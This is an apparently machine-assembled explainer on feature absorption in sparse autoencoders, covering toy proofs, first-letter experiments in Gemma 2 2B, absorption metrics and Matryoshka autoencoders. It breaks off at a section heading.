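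Anything left over must come from particular combinations of colour and shape rather than from either property alone. If nothing is left over across many inputs, a latent for blue squares is a shortcut introduced by the autoencoder.

This check requires inputs in which each property appears without the other. Colours and shapes provide them, but hardly any text mentions Einstein as someone other than a scientist. He is more like a special case of a general concept than like a blue square. The widest dictionary of Peng and colleagues contains similar cases, such as a latent for John Coltrane beneath latents for jazz and music. A separate latent for Einstein does no harm to the "scientist" latent if that latent still fires when he is mentioned, but training for sparsity rewards keeping it off.

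## How sparsity makes a general latent skip its special cases (2024)

When a dictionary has a latent for a general concept, such as "scientist", and another for a special case, such as Einstein, pressure for sparsity tends to make the general latent stop firing on the special case. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named this feature absorption. Its main example comes from spelling.

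Two features form a hierarchy if one of them, the child, never occurs without the other, the parent. The word "short" starts with S, so the feature "short" is a child of the feature "starts with S". The parent also occurs without this child, as in "snake".

### One latent instead of two

Suppose a network has a direction u for "starts with S" and a perpendicular direction v for "short", both of length 1. If we ignore everything else the network represents, the activation vector for "snake" is u and the one for "short" is u + v. A pure dictionary has one latent for each direction, and both fire on "short".

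The "short" latent can reconstruct "short" by itself if its decoder direction includes u as well as v. The "starts with S" latent must then stay off on "short", or the reconstruction would contain u twice. A negative encoder weight along v keeps it off, so its activation is 1 − 1 = 0 on "short" but still 1 on "snake".

| Dictionary | Latent | Encoder fires on | Decoder adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | parent's | words starting with S | "starts with S" |
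| Pure | child's | "short" | "short" |
| Absorbed | parent's | words starting with S, except "short" | "starts with S" |
| Absorbed | child's | "short" | "short" and "starts with S" |

Absorption changes only the encoder of the parent's latent and the decoder of the child's latent, so each becomes impure in a different way. The parent's latent doesn't fire on some inputs that contain its concept, though its decoder direction is still correct. The child's latent fires on the right inputs, but its decoder direction also includes the parent's concept.

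The gap is hard to notice because researchers usually interpret a latent by reading the inputs on which it fires most strongly. For the parent's latent, these inputs all start with S, so they don't show that "short" is missing. Chanin and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

A companion post, *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, contrasts absorption with ordinary feature splitting. A latent for "starts with L" might split into one for capital L and one for lowercase l, and both are still concepts that a person could name. Absorption instead produces a latent for "starts with L, with a bunch of exceptions" and a latent for "lion" that also carries "starts with L". (The term has another use. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, apply it to nearly the reverse case, in which a latent for a general concept such as fruit replaces the latents for apple, banana and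 pear.)

### Four features in fifty dimensions

To test whether a hierarchy is enough to cause absorption, the team generated data from four features with perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space. There was therefore no superposition, so interference between features could not affect the result. One feature was present on 25 percent of inputs and the other three on 5 percent each, always with strength 1. The autoencoder had four latents, one for each feature, and a standard L1 penalty.

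When the four features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them in both the encoder and the decoder. The team then made one of the rarer features occur only together with the common one, though still on 5 percent of inputs overall.

This time the autoencoder learned the absorbed solution. In the companion post's sample inputs, the parent's latent fires at 0.99 when the parent occurs alone and at 0 when the child is also present. When both occur, the child's latent fires at 1.42, about √2, the length of u + v. The latents for the two independent features stayed pure.

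The parent's latent never fired by mistake, but it missed a fifth of the inputs that contained its feature.

The two runs used the same directions and firing rates and differed only in how often the features occurred together. With independent features, the child occurs without the parent on 3.75 percent of inputs and with it on 1.25 percent, so a child latent that also carried the parent's direction would add it wrongly three times out of four. In the nested data, the child never occurs without the parent, so the same latent would not make this error.

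The nested data also meet the earlier condition for L1 to prefer the true axes to axes turned by 45 degrees. Inputs with one of the two features outnumber inputs with both by 4 to 1, well above the required 1.41 to 1. But that condition compares the true axes with a dictionary in which both directions have turned. Absorption turns only v and leaves u in place, so the L1 penalty on inputs with only the parent is no higher than before.

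### What each step towards absorption saves

Chanin and colleagues also proved that absorption lowers the loss. Their proof uses a number δ that runs from 0 for no absorption to 1 for full absorption, and gives the two latents these weights:

| Latent | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's | u − δv | u |
| Child's | v | v + δu |

If only the parent is present, the input is u. The parent's latent reads 1, the child's reads 0, and the output is u. If both are present, the input is u + v. The parent's latent reads 1 − δ and the child's reads 1, so the output is

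(1 − δ)u + (v + δu) = u + v

The two δ terms cancel, so the reconstruction is perfect for every δ. An input with neither feature gives zero. If the child appeared alone, the output would contain a δu term that was not in the input, but this cannot happen in a strict hierarchy.

So only the sparsity penalty depends on δ. Let p₁₁ be the fraction of inputs with both features and p₁₀ the fraction with the parent alone. The average total activation of the two latents is

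p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

This sparsity penalty falls as δ rises, provided the child feature ever occurs. In the toy data, p₁₁ is 0.05 and p₁₀ is 0.20, so the penalty drops from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption.

However, the proof doesn't fix the lengths of the decoder directions. The child's decoder direction has length √(1 + δ²), which grows from 1 to 1.41 while its activation stays at 1. Fixed lengths are meant to prevent longer decoder directions from allowing smaller activations, so the saving might have come from the added length.

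Most of it did not. To keep the decoder direction at length 1, divide it by √(1 + δ²) and multiply the latent's activation by the same number. The cost of a joint input is then

(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

which also falls all the way from δ = 0 to δ = 1.

| δ | Joint input, free lengths | Joint input, length 1 | Average cost, free lengths | Average cost, length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
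| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.62 | 0.275 | 0.281 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.25 | 0.271 |

About three fifths of the original reduction in the penalty remains. Some autoencoders let decoder directions have any length and weight each activation in the penalty by the length of its direction. This gives the same penalty here, and Dorrell shows that in general the two versions have the same best solutions, up to scaling.

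Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, extend the fixed-length result to features of unequal strength. If the parent is c times as strong as the child, full absorption lowers the sparsity penalty on an input containing both from 1 + c to √(1 + c²), in units of the child's strength. The penalty falls whenever c and the penalty weight are both positive.

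When the parent is strong, their formula also gives the child's latent a direction much closer to the parent's than to the child's own. With c = 3, the cosine similarities are 0.95 and 0.32, respectively. Such a latent would fire only on "short" but point almost entirely along "starts with S".

Both proofs compare particular dictionaries, and Chanin and colleagues note that their conclusion assumes training produces weights of this form. Still, the sparsity penalty falls as soon as δ moves away from 0, without worsening reconstruction, so the pure dictionary is not a local minimum of the loss.

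The fully absorbed dictionary, for its part, can't be beaten on these inputs. Decoder directions of length 1 can add up to a vector only if their activations total at least that vector's length. The length is 1 for the parent alone and √2 for the pair, and full absorption costs exactly that. It also needs just one active latent per input, so L0 can't go any lower either. (L0 gives no credit for partial progress, since both latents stay on until δ reaches 1.)

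The autoencoder can learn the pure dictionary, and did so in the independent run. That dictionary needs only four latents and reconstructs every nested input perfectly. Its only disadvantage is a higher loss, 0.30 compared with 0.27 for the absorbed dictionary. Longer training or a better optimiser would not bring it back, because the optimiser is already minimising the loss.

The size of the penalty hardly matters either. The toy autoencoder used a weight of only 0.00003, and it still absorbed the parent completely.

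### A pair latent with only one gap

Composition becomes absorption when one of the two properties never occurs without the other. With a latent for blue squares, neither the "blue" latent nor the "square" latent fires on blue squares. A latent for "short and starts with S" would likewise keep the latents for "short" and "starts with S" from firing on "short". But "short" always starts with S, so its own latent would have nothing left to fire on. The pair latent replaces it and fires on exactly the inputs that contain "short", so only the parent latent, "starts with S", is left with a gap.

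Absorption arises more easily than a blue-square latent because it reuses the latent that the child feature already has. A blue-square latent needs a spare latent or must take the place of a rarer feature, and the toy dictionary had no spare latents. Absorption improves sparsity less when the child feature is rarer, but it still improves it.

Dorrell places both arguments in a general account of what optimal dictionaries can contain. In that account, absorption is stable because it turns a hierarchy into mutually exclusive categories. For example, it replaces the overlapping categories "dog" and "labrador" with "labrador" and "dog of any other kind". Absorption is then feature splitting with a leftover category containing all cases without their own latent.

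Absorption can continue until no general latent is left. Suppose, using the toy model's rates, that the parent feature is present on 25 percent of inputs and has five children, each present on 5 percent and never together. If the dictionary has a latent for one child, the parent's latent fails to fire on a fifth of the parent's inputs. With latents for four children, it misses four fifths. With all five, it never fires, leaving only specific latents, as happened to base64 in the wider dictionaries of Bricken and colleagues.

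*Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* argues that nearly every concept in language is tied to others in this way, since any true statement of the form "X is Y" implies that X and Y co-occur. Some of its examples always hold, such as a dog being an animal or 3 being a number, but the sky is not always blue. The proof also assumes that the network represents a dog as the sum of an "animal" direction and a "dog" direction. If the network stored dogs along a single unrelated direction, the vector would contain no "animal" direction to absorb.

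This last condition raises a problem that was worse in the composed-latents experiments. The nested data contain u and u + v but never v alone, and the only reason to call v the child's true direction is that the experimenters put it there. The direction for "short" could instead be u + v. The child's latent would then be pure, and the parent's latent would correctly stay off because u was never separately present.

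That reply is hard to refute in the toy data, though the case for the parent is stronger than it was for the four features of Anders and colleagues. The parent appears alone on 20 percent of inputs, so at least its direction is visible in the data. But the vectors can't settle whether u is still there as a separate part when "short" occurs. In a real network, we can check whether later layers use the u component of "short" to work out its first letter. If they do, the parent is present and its latent has missed it. Chanin and colleagues went on to test this in a language model.

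### Relaxing the assumptions

Absorption arises most easily under a strict hierarchy with fixed strengths, so the team relaxed these conditions one at a time, keeping four features and four latents. The table shows the activations on an input with both parent and child at strength 1. In a pure dictionary, the parent and child latents would each activate at 1, for a total of 2.

| Data | Parent's latent | Child's latent | Total |
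|---|---|---|---|
| Strict hierarchy, fixed strengths | 0 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| Parent's strength varies | 0.22 | 1.27 | 1.49 |
| Child sometimes alone, penalty weight 0.005 | 0.61 | 1.07 | 1.68 |
| Child sometimes alone, penalty weight 0.02 | 0 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

#### Varying strengths

When the parent's strength varies a little around 1, the child's latent can no longer always reproduce the right mixture, because its single decoder direction fixes the ratio of parent to child. The parent's latent makes up any shortfall. It fires at 0.22 when the parent has strength 1 and at 0.12 when the strength is 0.9, so the child's latent must be supplying 0.78 in both cases. At strength 0.75, the child's latent supplies slightly too much, so the parent's latent stays off.

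Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. It keeps most of the reduction in L1, with a total of 1.49 instead of 2, but it doesn't reduce L0 on inputs where both latents fire.

Partial absorption is less harmful than full absorption for someone using the parent's latent as a detector, but it is more confusing. The latent still responds to "short", but at about a fifth of its normal strength. Whether that counts as detection depends on the threshold, and a small drop in the parent's strength eliminates the response.

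#### A child that sometimes occurs alone

In the next variant, the child occurred with the parent 95 percent of the time and alone the other 5 percent. Absorption now causes reconstruction error, because a child's latent that carries some of the parent's direction wrongly adds it when the child is alone. This error is squared in the loss, so a small amount of absorption adds very little to it, while the reduction in the L1 penalty on joint inputs is roughly proportional to the amount absorbed. As expected from this tradeoff, absorption depended on the penalty weight. At a weight of 0.005, the parent's latent still fired on joint inputs, with an activation of 0.61, but at 0.02 it did not fire on them.

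The stronger penalty made reconstruction worse when the child occurred alone. In those cases the child's latent fired at 0.70. Since its direction was by then close to an equal mix of parent and child, the output would have been about half the child plus half the absent parent. This error remains after training because the child occurs alone in only one in twenty of its appearances.

In this run, the encoder of the child's latent also started to respond to the parent's direction, which it doesn't do in a strict hierarchy. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* reports this as unexplained, but the activations suggest a reason. The latent has to fire at 1.40 when parent and child occur together and at only 0.70 when the child occurs alone, and a linear encoder can produce that difference only by adding 0.70 for the parent. A negative offset can then keep the latent off when the parent occurs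 without the child.

#### A fixed number of active latents

The same pattern of absorption appeared without an L1 penalty, in a BatchTopK autoencoder. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of inputs, k per input on average. This experiment used 12 perpendicular features and k = 2. The parent was present on 40 percent of inputs, the child on 60 percent of those, and the other ten features on 15 percent each.

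At these rates, a pure dictionary would need an average of 0.40 + 0.24 + 1.50 = 2.14 active latents per input, which is more than the limit allows. Absorption lowers the average to 1.90 by removing the parent's latent from the 24 percent of inputs that have both features. So here, unlike in the L1 experiments, a pure dictionary could not have reconstructed everything, and absorption was a way to fit within the limit.

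With k = 3, both dictionaries would fit, so reconstruction error would favor neither absorption nor purity.

### Tying the encoder to the decoder

Absorption always produces a mismatch between a latent's encoder and decoder vectors, so the companion post tried tied weights, in which each latent uses a single vector for both. Tied weights block absorption because a child's latent pointing along u + v would also activate when the parent occurs alone, and a parent's latent pointing along u would activate on "short" whether or not that was useful.

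In the four-feature hierarchy, tying the weights removed absorption completely, and the autoencoder learned the true features. The post then repeated the test in superposition, with ten features in nine dimensions and cosine similarities of about ±0.1 between them. The ordinary autoencoder again absorbed the parent feature. The tied autoencoder recovered all ten directions, but its reconstruction was no longer perfect.

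That loss of accuracy comes from giving up separate (untied) weights, which help the encoder cope with interference. One reader, commenting on the post, agreed that untied weights were "a weird hack" but warned that autoencoders on real problems become much less sparse without them. The reader added that the latents found with untied weights are mostly interpretable and useful.

The post's author replied that losing sparsity might not matter if that sparsity came from absorption. A language model surely represents some properties that are often present, such as whether a word is a noun, and a faithful dictionary would need latents that fire just as often.

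The author also questioned the evidence for untying, because absorption produces a difference between learned encoders and decoders. Bricken and colleagues had taken such a difference as a sign that the two need separate weights. In the toy hierarchy, the parent's encoder u − v has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to its decoder u. For a parent that skips three equally strong children, the similarity is 0.5, the same as the median in Nanda's replication. Interference also lowers the similarity, so this match isn't enough to tell how much of the gap in real dictionaries comes from absorption.

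Another reader proposed using the mismatch, without retraining anything, by looking up the strongest inputs for a latent's encoder and decoder directions separately. This would work in the toy hierarchy because the parent's decoder direction is intact and "short" scores as highly along it as any other S-word. The reader expected readings along the decoder direction to be less clean in a real network, especially the weaker ones.

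Tying did not work as well in real networks. A follow-up post, *Broken Latents*, reports that tied autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B still appeared to show absorption or something like it. In toy data, tying failed when the dictionary had fewer latents than features, which is presumably always the case for a language model. *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes an error that tying cannot prevent. When a dictionary has a latent for the parent but none for the child, the parent's latent includes some of the child's direction, about equally in its encoder and decoder.

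## Finding and measuring absorption in language models (2024 to 2026)

Chanin and colleagues studied first letters in Gemma 2 2B to see whether a real network uses the "starts with S" part of "short". First letters suit this test because every word's first letter is known, the model is good at identifying it, and any word could be a child feature of that letter.

### Probes and latents for 26 letters

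The prompts contain a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", then an unfinished line, "dog has the first letter:", which the model should complete with D. The team took the activation vector at "dog" from the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. All the words were single tokens. For each letter, the team trained a linear probe on 80 percent of the words and kept the rest for testing.

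The autoencoders came from Gemma Scope, a public collection by Google DeepMind, and each had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. For each letter, the team chose the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the letter's probe. One latent, or at most a couple, clearly stood out for each letter, and a second selection method gave nearly the same results.

These latents looked like letter detectors, but no autoencoder's latents did as well as the probes. The team scored both with F1, which combines precision (Bricken and colleagues call it specificity) and recall (sensitivity) and equals 1 for a perfect detector. Latents tended to have high precision and low recall in autoencoders with a low L0, and the opposite in those with a high L0. Average F1 peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. The best L0 varied by letter, and for Z it was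 the lowest.

Absorption can explain only one side of this trade-off. In the toy model, the parent's latent missed cases but never fired by mistake, which fits the low-L0 latents. The false positives at high L0 must have another cause, possibly the mixing of correlated features that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found when L0 is too high.

### The case of "short"

Latent 6510 in one of the autoencoders (layer 3, 16,000 latents, L0 of 59) seems to detect words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. In a sample prompt, it fires on every S-word except "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word such as "short" and "SHORT", fires there instead.

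The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much of the probe direction to the reconstruction as latent 6510 normally does. In the toy model, the absorbing latent had a similarity of 0.71 to the parent because parent and child were equally strong. A latent for a real word presumably also represents the word's meaning and grammar, so the letter is a small part of its direction and easy to overlook.

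To test whether this small part matters, the team measured how much the model favoured the correct letter, taking that letter's score (logit) minus the average score of the other 25. They then set one latent at a time to zero and recomputed the difference, adding the autoencoder's reconstruction error back in so that nothing else changed. Setting latent 1085 to zero lowered the difference by more than 6, while no other latent changed it by even 0.5.

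This alone doesn't show that the letter component is responsible, since the model might work out the S from the rest of what latent 1085 represents. So the team split its contribution in two. If a is the latent's activation, d its decoder direction and p the probe direction with length 1, then

ad = a(d·p)p + a(d − (d·p)p)

The first term lies along the probe and the second is everything else. Ordinary ablation removes both. When the team projected the probe direction out of the latent first, ablation removed only the second term and no longer affected the letter. The model was therefore relying on the first term.

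Later layers use the "starts with S" component of "short" to name its first letter, so the latent fails to activate for a concept that is present. At least for this word, this answers the objection that "short" might have its own direction instead.

### The absorption rate

To count such cases, Chanin and colleagues used a fixed procedure for each letter:

1. Find the main latents. Train a classifier on the single best latent, then on the best two, and so on. Each additional latent counts as a main latent if it raises F1 by more than 0.03.
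2. Collect the test words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are off. If there are more than 200, take a random sample of 200.
3. Estimate the ablation effect of every latent on these words, using integrated gradients, a faster approximation to switching latents off one by one.
4. Count a word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.

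The result is

absorption rate = absorbed words / words with that letter that the probe classifies correctly

The first step avoids counting ordinary feature splitting as absorption. In one autoencoder at layer 0, for example, using the separate latents for lowercase l and capital L together raises F1 by about 0.08, so both count as main latents. When a letter has no such split, adding more latents typically raises F1 by less than 0.01.

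The team chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, and reports that an F1 jump anywhere from 0.01 to 0.05, or an ablation margin from 0.5 to 3.0, would work about as well. Passing the similarity threshold is weak evidence that a latent is related to the letter, because in the 2,304-dimensional space of Gemma 2 2B's activations, about one random direction in nine has a similarity above 0.025 to any given probe. The team uses this threshold mainly to avoid running ablations on latents that obviously have nothing to do with the letter, and the ablation margin is the main test.

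The rate is probably too low, because it counts only cases where the main latents are completely off and a single other latent dominates. This excludes partial absorption and cases where several latents together represent the letter.

It also stops working after layer 17 of the model's 26 layers. Around layer 18, attention copies the first letter from the word's position to the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer. In later layers, changing the activation vector at the word's position has almost no effect on the answer, whether or not a latent has absorbed the letter.

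### Wider and sparser dictionaries absorb more

Every autoencoder that Chanin and colleagues tested showed some absorption. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and at lower L0. It differed greatly between letters but showed no clear pattern across layers 0 to 17. To check that the effect was not peculiar to Gemma Scope, they trained L1 autoencoders on early layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and TopK autoencoders on the Llama model. Absorption appeared in all of them.

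The effect of width makes sense because a wider dictionary has room for more single-word latents, each of which can absorb a letter. The effect of L0 fits the looser toy variant, in which the child feature sometimes occurred alone and a stronger sparsity penalty led to more absorption.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, found that absorption was much less common at higher L0 in TopK autoencoders with about 65,000 latents. It affected 22 to 32 percent of cases at an L0 of 20 to 40, but at most 2.4 percent at an L0 of 160 or more.

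A higher L0 can reduce absorption, but it also makes the letter latents less precise. Chanin and colleagues concluded that changing width or sparsity helps but does not solve the problem.

### Measuring without ablation

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) made absorption one of eight standard tests and applied them to more than 200 autoencoders. Chanin and Till built its absorption test, which replaces ablation with a calculation along the probe direction.

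Each active latent contributes its activation times d·p to the reconstruction along the probe. Let M be the total from the main latents and A the total from other latents with positive contributions. If the probe classifies the word correctly and M is smaller than the projection of the activation vector itself, the word's score is

A / (A + M)

Otherwise the score is zero. The final score is the average over all words that the probe classifies correctly. (SAEBench's charts show 1 minus this number, so that higher is better.)

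This version works at every layer and doesn't need a prompt that makes the model state the letter. It also captures partial and shared absorption. The team inspected cases by hand and found that most absorption in some autoencoders was partial, shared or both. As in the original study, scores worsened as dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, though only slightly for one nested design, and improved at higher L0. So the L0 effect in the original study was not just full absorption turning into partial absorption.

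Unlike the earlier score, the new one gives no evidence that the model uses the component it measures. A projection can be a poor guide to causal effects. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares the effect of ablating a latent, as implied by a probe, with the measured effect. Where the two had the same sign, the probe overstated the effect by a median factor of about 7.5 to 11. Those probes used only the last position in the text, so the factor may not apply to first-letter features, but the same kind of error is possible.

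The default settings are also very permissive, accepting any number of latents with a positive contribution, however small. In thousands of dimensions, about half of all unrelated latents will have a slightly positive projection by chance, so some of what the score counts is probably not absorption. *AbsTopK* (2025) describes stricter settings, under which an absorbing latent must have a similarity of at least 0.025 to the probe, and the absorbing latents must supply at least 40 percent of the letter's signal.

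#### One dictionary, two scores

Suppose the probe correctly classifies 1,000 test words that start with S, and an autoencoder handles them as follows.

| Words | Main latents supply | Other latents supply | Absorbed by the ablation rule | SAEBench score per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | all of the S signal | none | no | 0 |
| 100 | half | half | no | 0.5 |
| 60 | none | all, from one latent | yes | 1 |
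| 25 | none | all, from two equal latents | no | 1 |
| 15 | none | none | no | 0 |

The main latents are off on 100 of the 1,000 words, a miss rate of 10 percent. Under the ablation rule, 60 words count as absorbed, so the absorption rate is 6 percent. The SAEBench score is (50 + 60 + 25)/1,000, or 13.5 percent.

Suppose that on the first 800 words the main latents supply only 90 percent of the signal, and small chance overlaps with other latents supply the rest. Each of these words then scores 0.1, and the total rises to 21.5 percent, even though the latents fire on the same words as before.

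SAEBench also reports a stricter measure, the full absorption rate. According to *AdaptiveK* (2025), it counts a word only if the main latents are inactive and one other latent supplies nearly all of the letter's signal. In the example, this rate would again be 6 percent.

The two SAEBench absorption scores can rank autoencoders in opposite orders. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, tested autoencoders on layer 12 of a copy of Gemma 2 2B with half its weights removed. Higher is worse on both scores. A Gemma Scope autoencoder had an average score of 0.106 and a full absorption rate of 0.102, while one trained from scratch on the reduced model had an average score of 0.355 and a full absorption rate of 0.001. Presumably the letter signal in the second autoencoder was spread over many latents, with none dominant.

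#### Later layers and other models

The projection method has been most useful for layers where ablation can't be used. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026) applied it to all 26 layers of the unmodified Gemma 2 2B. Full absorption averaged 3.5 percent in layers 0 to 8, 5.9 percent in layers 9 to 17, and 13.7 percent in layers 18 to 25. The rates are highest in the layers where the model has already moved the letter elsewhere. The latents there still miss the letter, but this may have little to do with how the model produces its answer.

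Gemma 2 9B averaged 6.5 percent, while Mistral 7B averaged 41.5 percent over the three layers with available autoencoders. The Mistral autoencoders came from a different source, so the gap may be due more to their training than to the model. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili also note that, according to SAEBench, the test is reliable only for models with at least 2 billion parameters, because smaller ones may not represent first letters clearly enough. The Qwen and Llama models in the original study are smaller than that.

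### Is the absorbing latent really a child?

The explanation of absorption assumes that the specific latent represents a special case of the general latent's concept. Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested this assumption by comparing the sets of tokens on which latents fire, and found that it often did not hold.

In a TopK autoencoder with about 4,000 latents, the main latent for "starts with S" missed 682 test tokens. Other latents absorbed 486 of these, and latent 2108 alone absorbed 306. But only 56 percent of the tokens that activate latent 2108 start with S. The rest contain "st" somewhere else, as in "isStatic" and "RestController". The latent detects the letters "st" in any position, which overlaps with "starts with S" but isn't a special case of it.

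The same pattern held for most of the 7,067 absorbing latents in the study. Zhang, Lin and colleagues report that none of them fired only on tokens where the parent latent also fired, and conclude that absorption occurs between overlapping concepts rather than between parent and child. This is weak evidence, because an absorbing latent by definition fires on tokens that the parent latent misses. A better reason to doubt a strict hierarchy is that about half of the tokens on which these latents fired did not start with the letter.

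If "st" is not a child of S, a latent for "st" that also carries the S direction should wrongly add that direction on "RestController". The toy variant with imperfect nesting showed that training an autoencoder for sparsity can introduce some error of this kind. The error may also be smaller than it seems, because the letter latents responded to a letter near the start of a token, not strictly to the first one.

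Absorption accounted for only 19 percent of the tokens that the letters' latents missed across all the autoencoders, though the share was 50 to 71 percent in the wider TopK autoencoders with an L0 of 80 or less. Other tokens were missed because some very sparse L1 autoencoders had no latent for the letter, or because the model represented the letter only weakly. The latents also missed many Indonesian verbs with the prefixes "ber-" and "meN-" that the probe classified correctly, but only 7 of these 327 misses were absorbed. Establishing absorption therefore requires evidence that a second latent carries the missing direction, as well as low recall.

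### Concepts other than first letters

Most of the evidence still comes from spelling, an unusual thing for a language model to represent. It isn't clear whether a latent for "mammal" fails to activate on "pig" as often as a latent for "starts with S" fails to activate on "short".

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured absorption for families of related concepts in GPT-2 and found more of it in ordinary autoencoders than in their own design, which gives a feature several directions. Zhang, Lin and colleagues used lists of words, such as weekdays or months, that belong to a larger group, such as words about time. If latents followed this hierarchy, the latent for a list would fire only on tokens where the group's latent also fires, but this happened in only 12 percent of cases. In 60 percent, neither latent's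 set of tokens contained the other's, compared with 13 percent when the researchers replaced the list with random words from the group. This could happen if the group's latent didn't fire on weekdays, but the comparison doesn't test whether another latent had absorbed the group's direction.

*HiPACE*, by Zhang and colleagues, covers a wider range of meanings, using families of nouns from the lexical database WordNet. But it compares decoder directions for parent and child concepts in a small model and doesn't count missed firings, so its results can't confirm or refute the first-letter findings. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, by Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), also reports that absorption disrupts hierarchies in vision models.

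A more natural test is to make a prompt more specific, for example by adding an adjective, and see which latents stop activating. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that many do. Absorption is probably not the main cause. It would produce this effect, since a more specific latent could replace a general one, but the results were broadly the same for autoencoders designed to reduce absorption.

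### How far to trust the probe

Both absorption measures treat the linear probe as ground truth. A probe shows that a linear classifier can recover the letter from the activation vector, but not that the model represents the letter along the probe's exact direction, or that it uses that direction at all.

A probe for S can learn any direction that predicts S in its training examples, including directions specific to particular words. If "SHORT" is in the training set, the probe might point slightly towards the meaning of "short". The latent for that word would then have a positive similarity to the probe even if it had absorbed nothing. Testing on held-out tokens only partly guards against this, because " short" and "SHORT" are separate tokens, so one can be in the training set and the other in the test set.

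Ablation provides some protection against an inaccurate probe. Removing the probe component of latent 1085 eliminated the latent's effect on the model's answer, which would be surprising if that component were only a by-product of the probe's training. The SAEBench score does not include this check, so it depends more on the probe being right.

These measurements also assume that the human label matches the model's own concept. If the model's concept is "S near the start", a latent that follows it perfectly will make mistakes when scored against "starts with S". These mistakes would lower its F1 without being evidence that sparsity had damaged anything. Absorption is easier to defend as a measure than the raw error rate because it requires a second latent to supply the missing signal.

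### Using an absorbed latent

When someone uses a latent as a detector, it matters more that its misses are hard to predict than why they happen. Lowering the threshold of latent 6510 wouldn't make it detect "short", because its activation on that word is zero. Chanin and colleagues point out that such misses would be serious for a latent meant to track bias or deceptive behaviour, where the missed cases might be the important ones.

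Adding the absorbing latents to the detector is possible but laborious. In one TopK autoencoder with about 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40, Zhang, Lin and colleagues counted around 79 absorbing latents per letter, 26 of which were needed to cover half of the absorbed tokens. Many also fire on words that don't start with the letter, so a detector that included them would produce false positives. Anyone with enough labelled examples to find all these latents could train a linear probe instead, which works better for first letters. Autoencoders are most attractive for concepts that nobody has labelled, but missed cases are also hardest to discover for those concepts.

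Absorption also complicates circuits, which describe how a limited set of a model's parts pass information to one another to compute something. In a circuit built from latents, the information that "snake" starts with S might come from a "starts with S" latent, while the same information about "short" comes from the latent for that word. The model may use the same direction for both words, but the circuit would show two mechanisms, and a full account of first letters could need a separate latent for every absorbed word.

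Absorption also complicates interventions. Switching off latent 6510 would leave the S in "short" untouched, while switching off latent 1085 to study the word's meaning would also remove its first letter. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the model's answer by turning off the latent for the correct letter and turning on the latent for another. In the best autoencoders, at layers 7 to 9, this often worked, but individual words differed widely from the average. The answer switched completely to the new letter for some words and did not change at all for others.

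## Nested dictionaries and the hedging error (late 2024 to 2025)

The "starts with S" latent can stay off on "short" only because the "short" latent supplies the missing direction. If the autoencoder also had to reconstruct "short" without the "short" latent, leaving the "starts with S" latent off would cause an error that training would act to reduce.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method based on this idea, which Bussmann and Nabeshima had reached separately in late 2024. A Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries, each inside the next.

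### A loss for every dictionary

The latents have a fixed order. For each of several sizes m, up to the full width, let x̂ₘ be the reconstruction from the first m latents alone and fₘ their activations. Training minimises the sum over all the sizes:

Σₘ ( ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + λ‖fₘ‖₁ )

TopK and BatchTopK versions have no second term.

The encoder computes each latent's activation once, and every reconstruction that includes the latent uses that value. A latent therefore can't be active in the small dictionary and inactive in the large one.

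Take the earlier toy data, in which the parent occurs alone (u) on 20 percent of inputs and with its child (u + v) on 5 percent. The inner dictionary has only the parent's latent, and the outer one has both. The outer dictionary reconstructs everything perfectly with or without absorption, but the inner one does not:

| Input | Inner error, pure parent latent | Inner error, absorbed parent latent |
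|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 0 |
| u + v | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Full absorption still lowers the sparsity penalty, by about 0.08λ over the two dictionaries. But it now adds 0.05 to the reconstruction error, so it lowers the total loss only if λ is above roughly 0.6. The toy autoencoder that absorbed its parent completely had a λ of 0.00003. A partial gap can still lower the loss, because the added error grows with the square of the gap, but the best gap is only about as large as λ.

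This protection depends on the parent's latent coming first. A small dictionary reduces its error most by representing the features that contribute most to the activation vectors, and a feature's contribution is roughly its frequency times its squared strength. A parent is always at least as frequent as its child, but a much stronger child could still take the parent's place in the smaller dictionary and absorb the parent as before. The method also doesn't prevent absorption among latents that enter at the same step. In the team's main language-model experiment, more than half of the 65,536 latents entered at the last step.

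### Fewer gaps, slightly worse reconstruction

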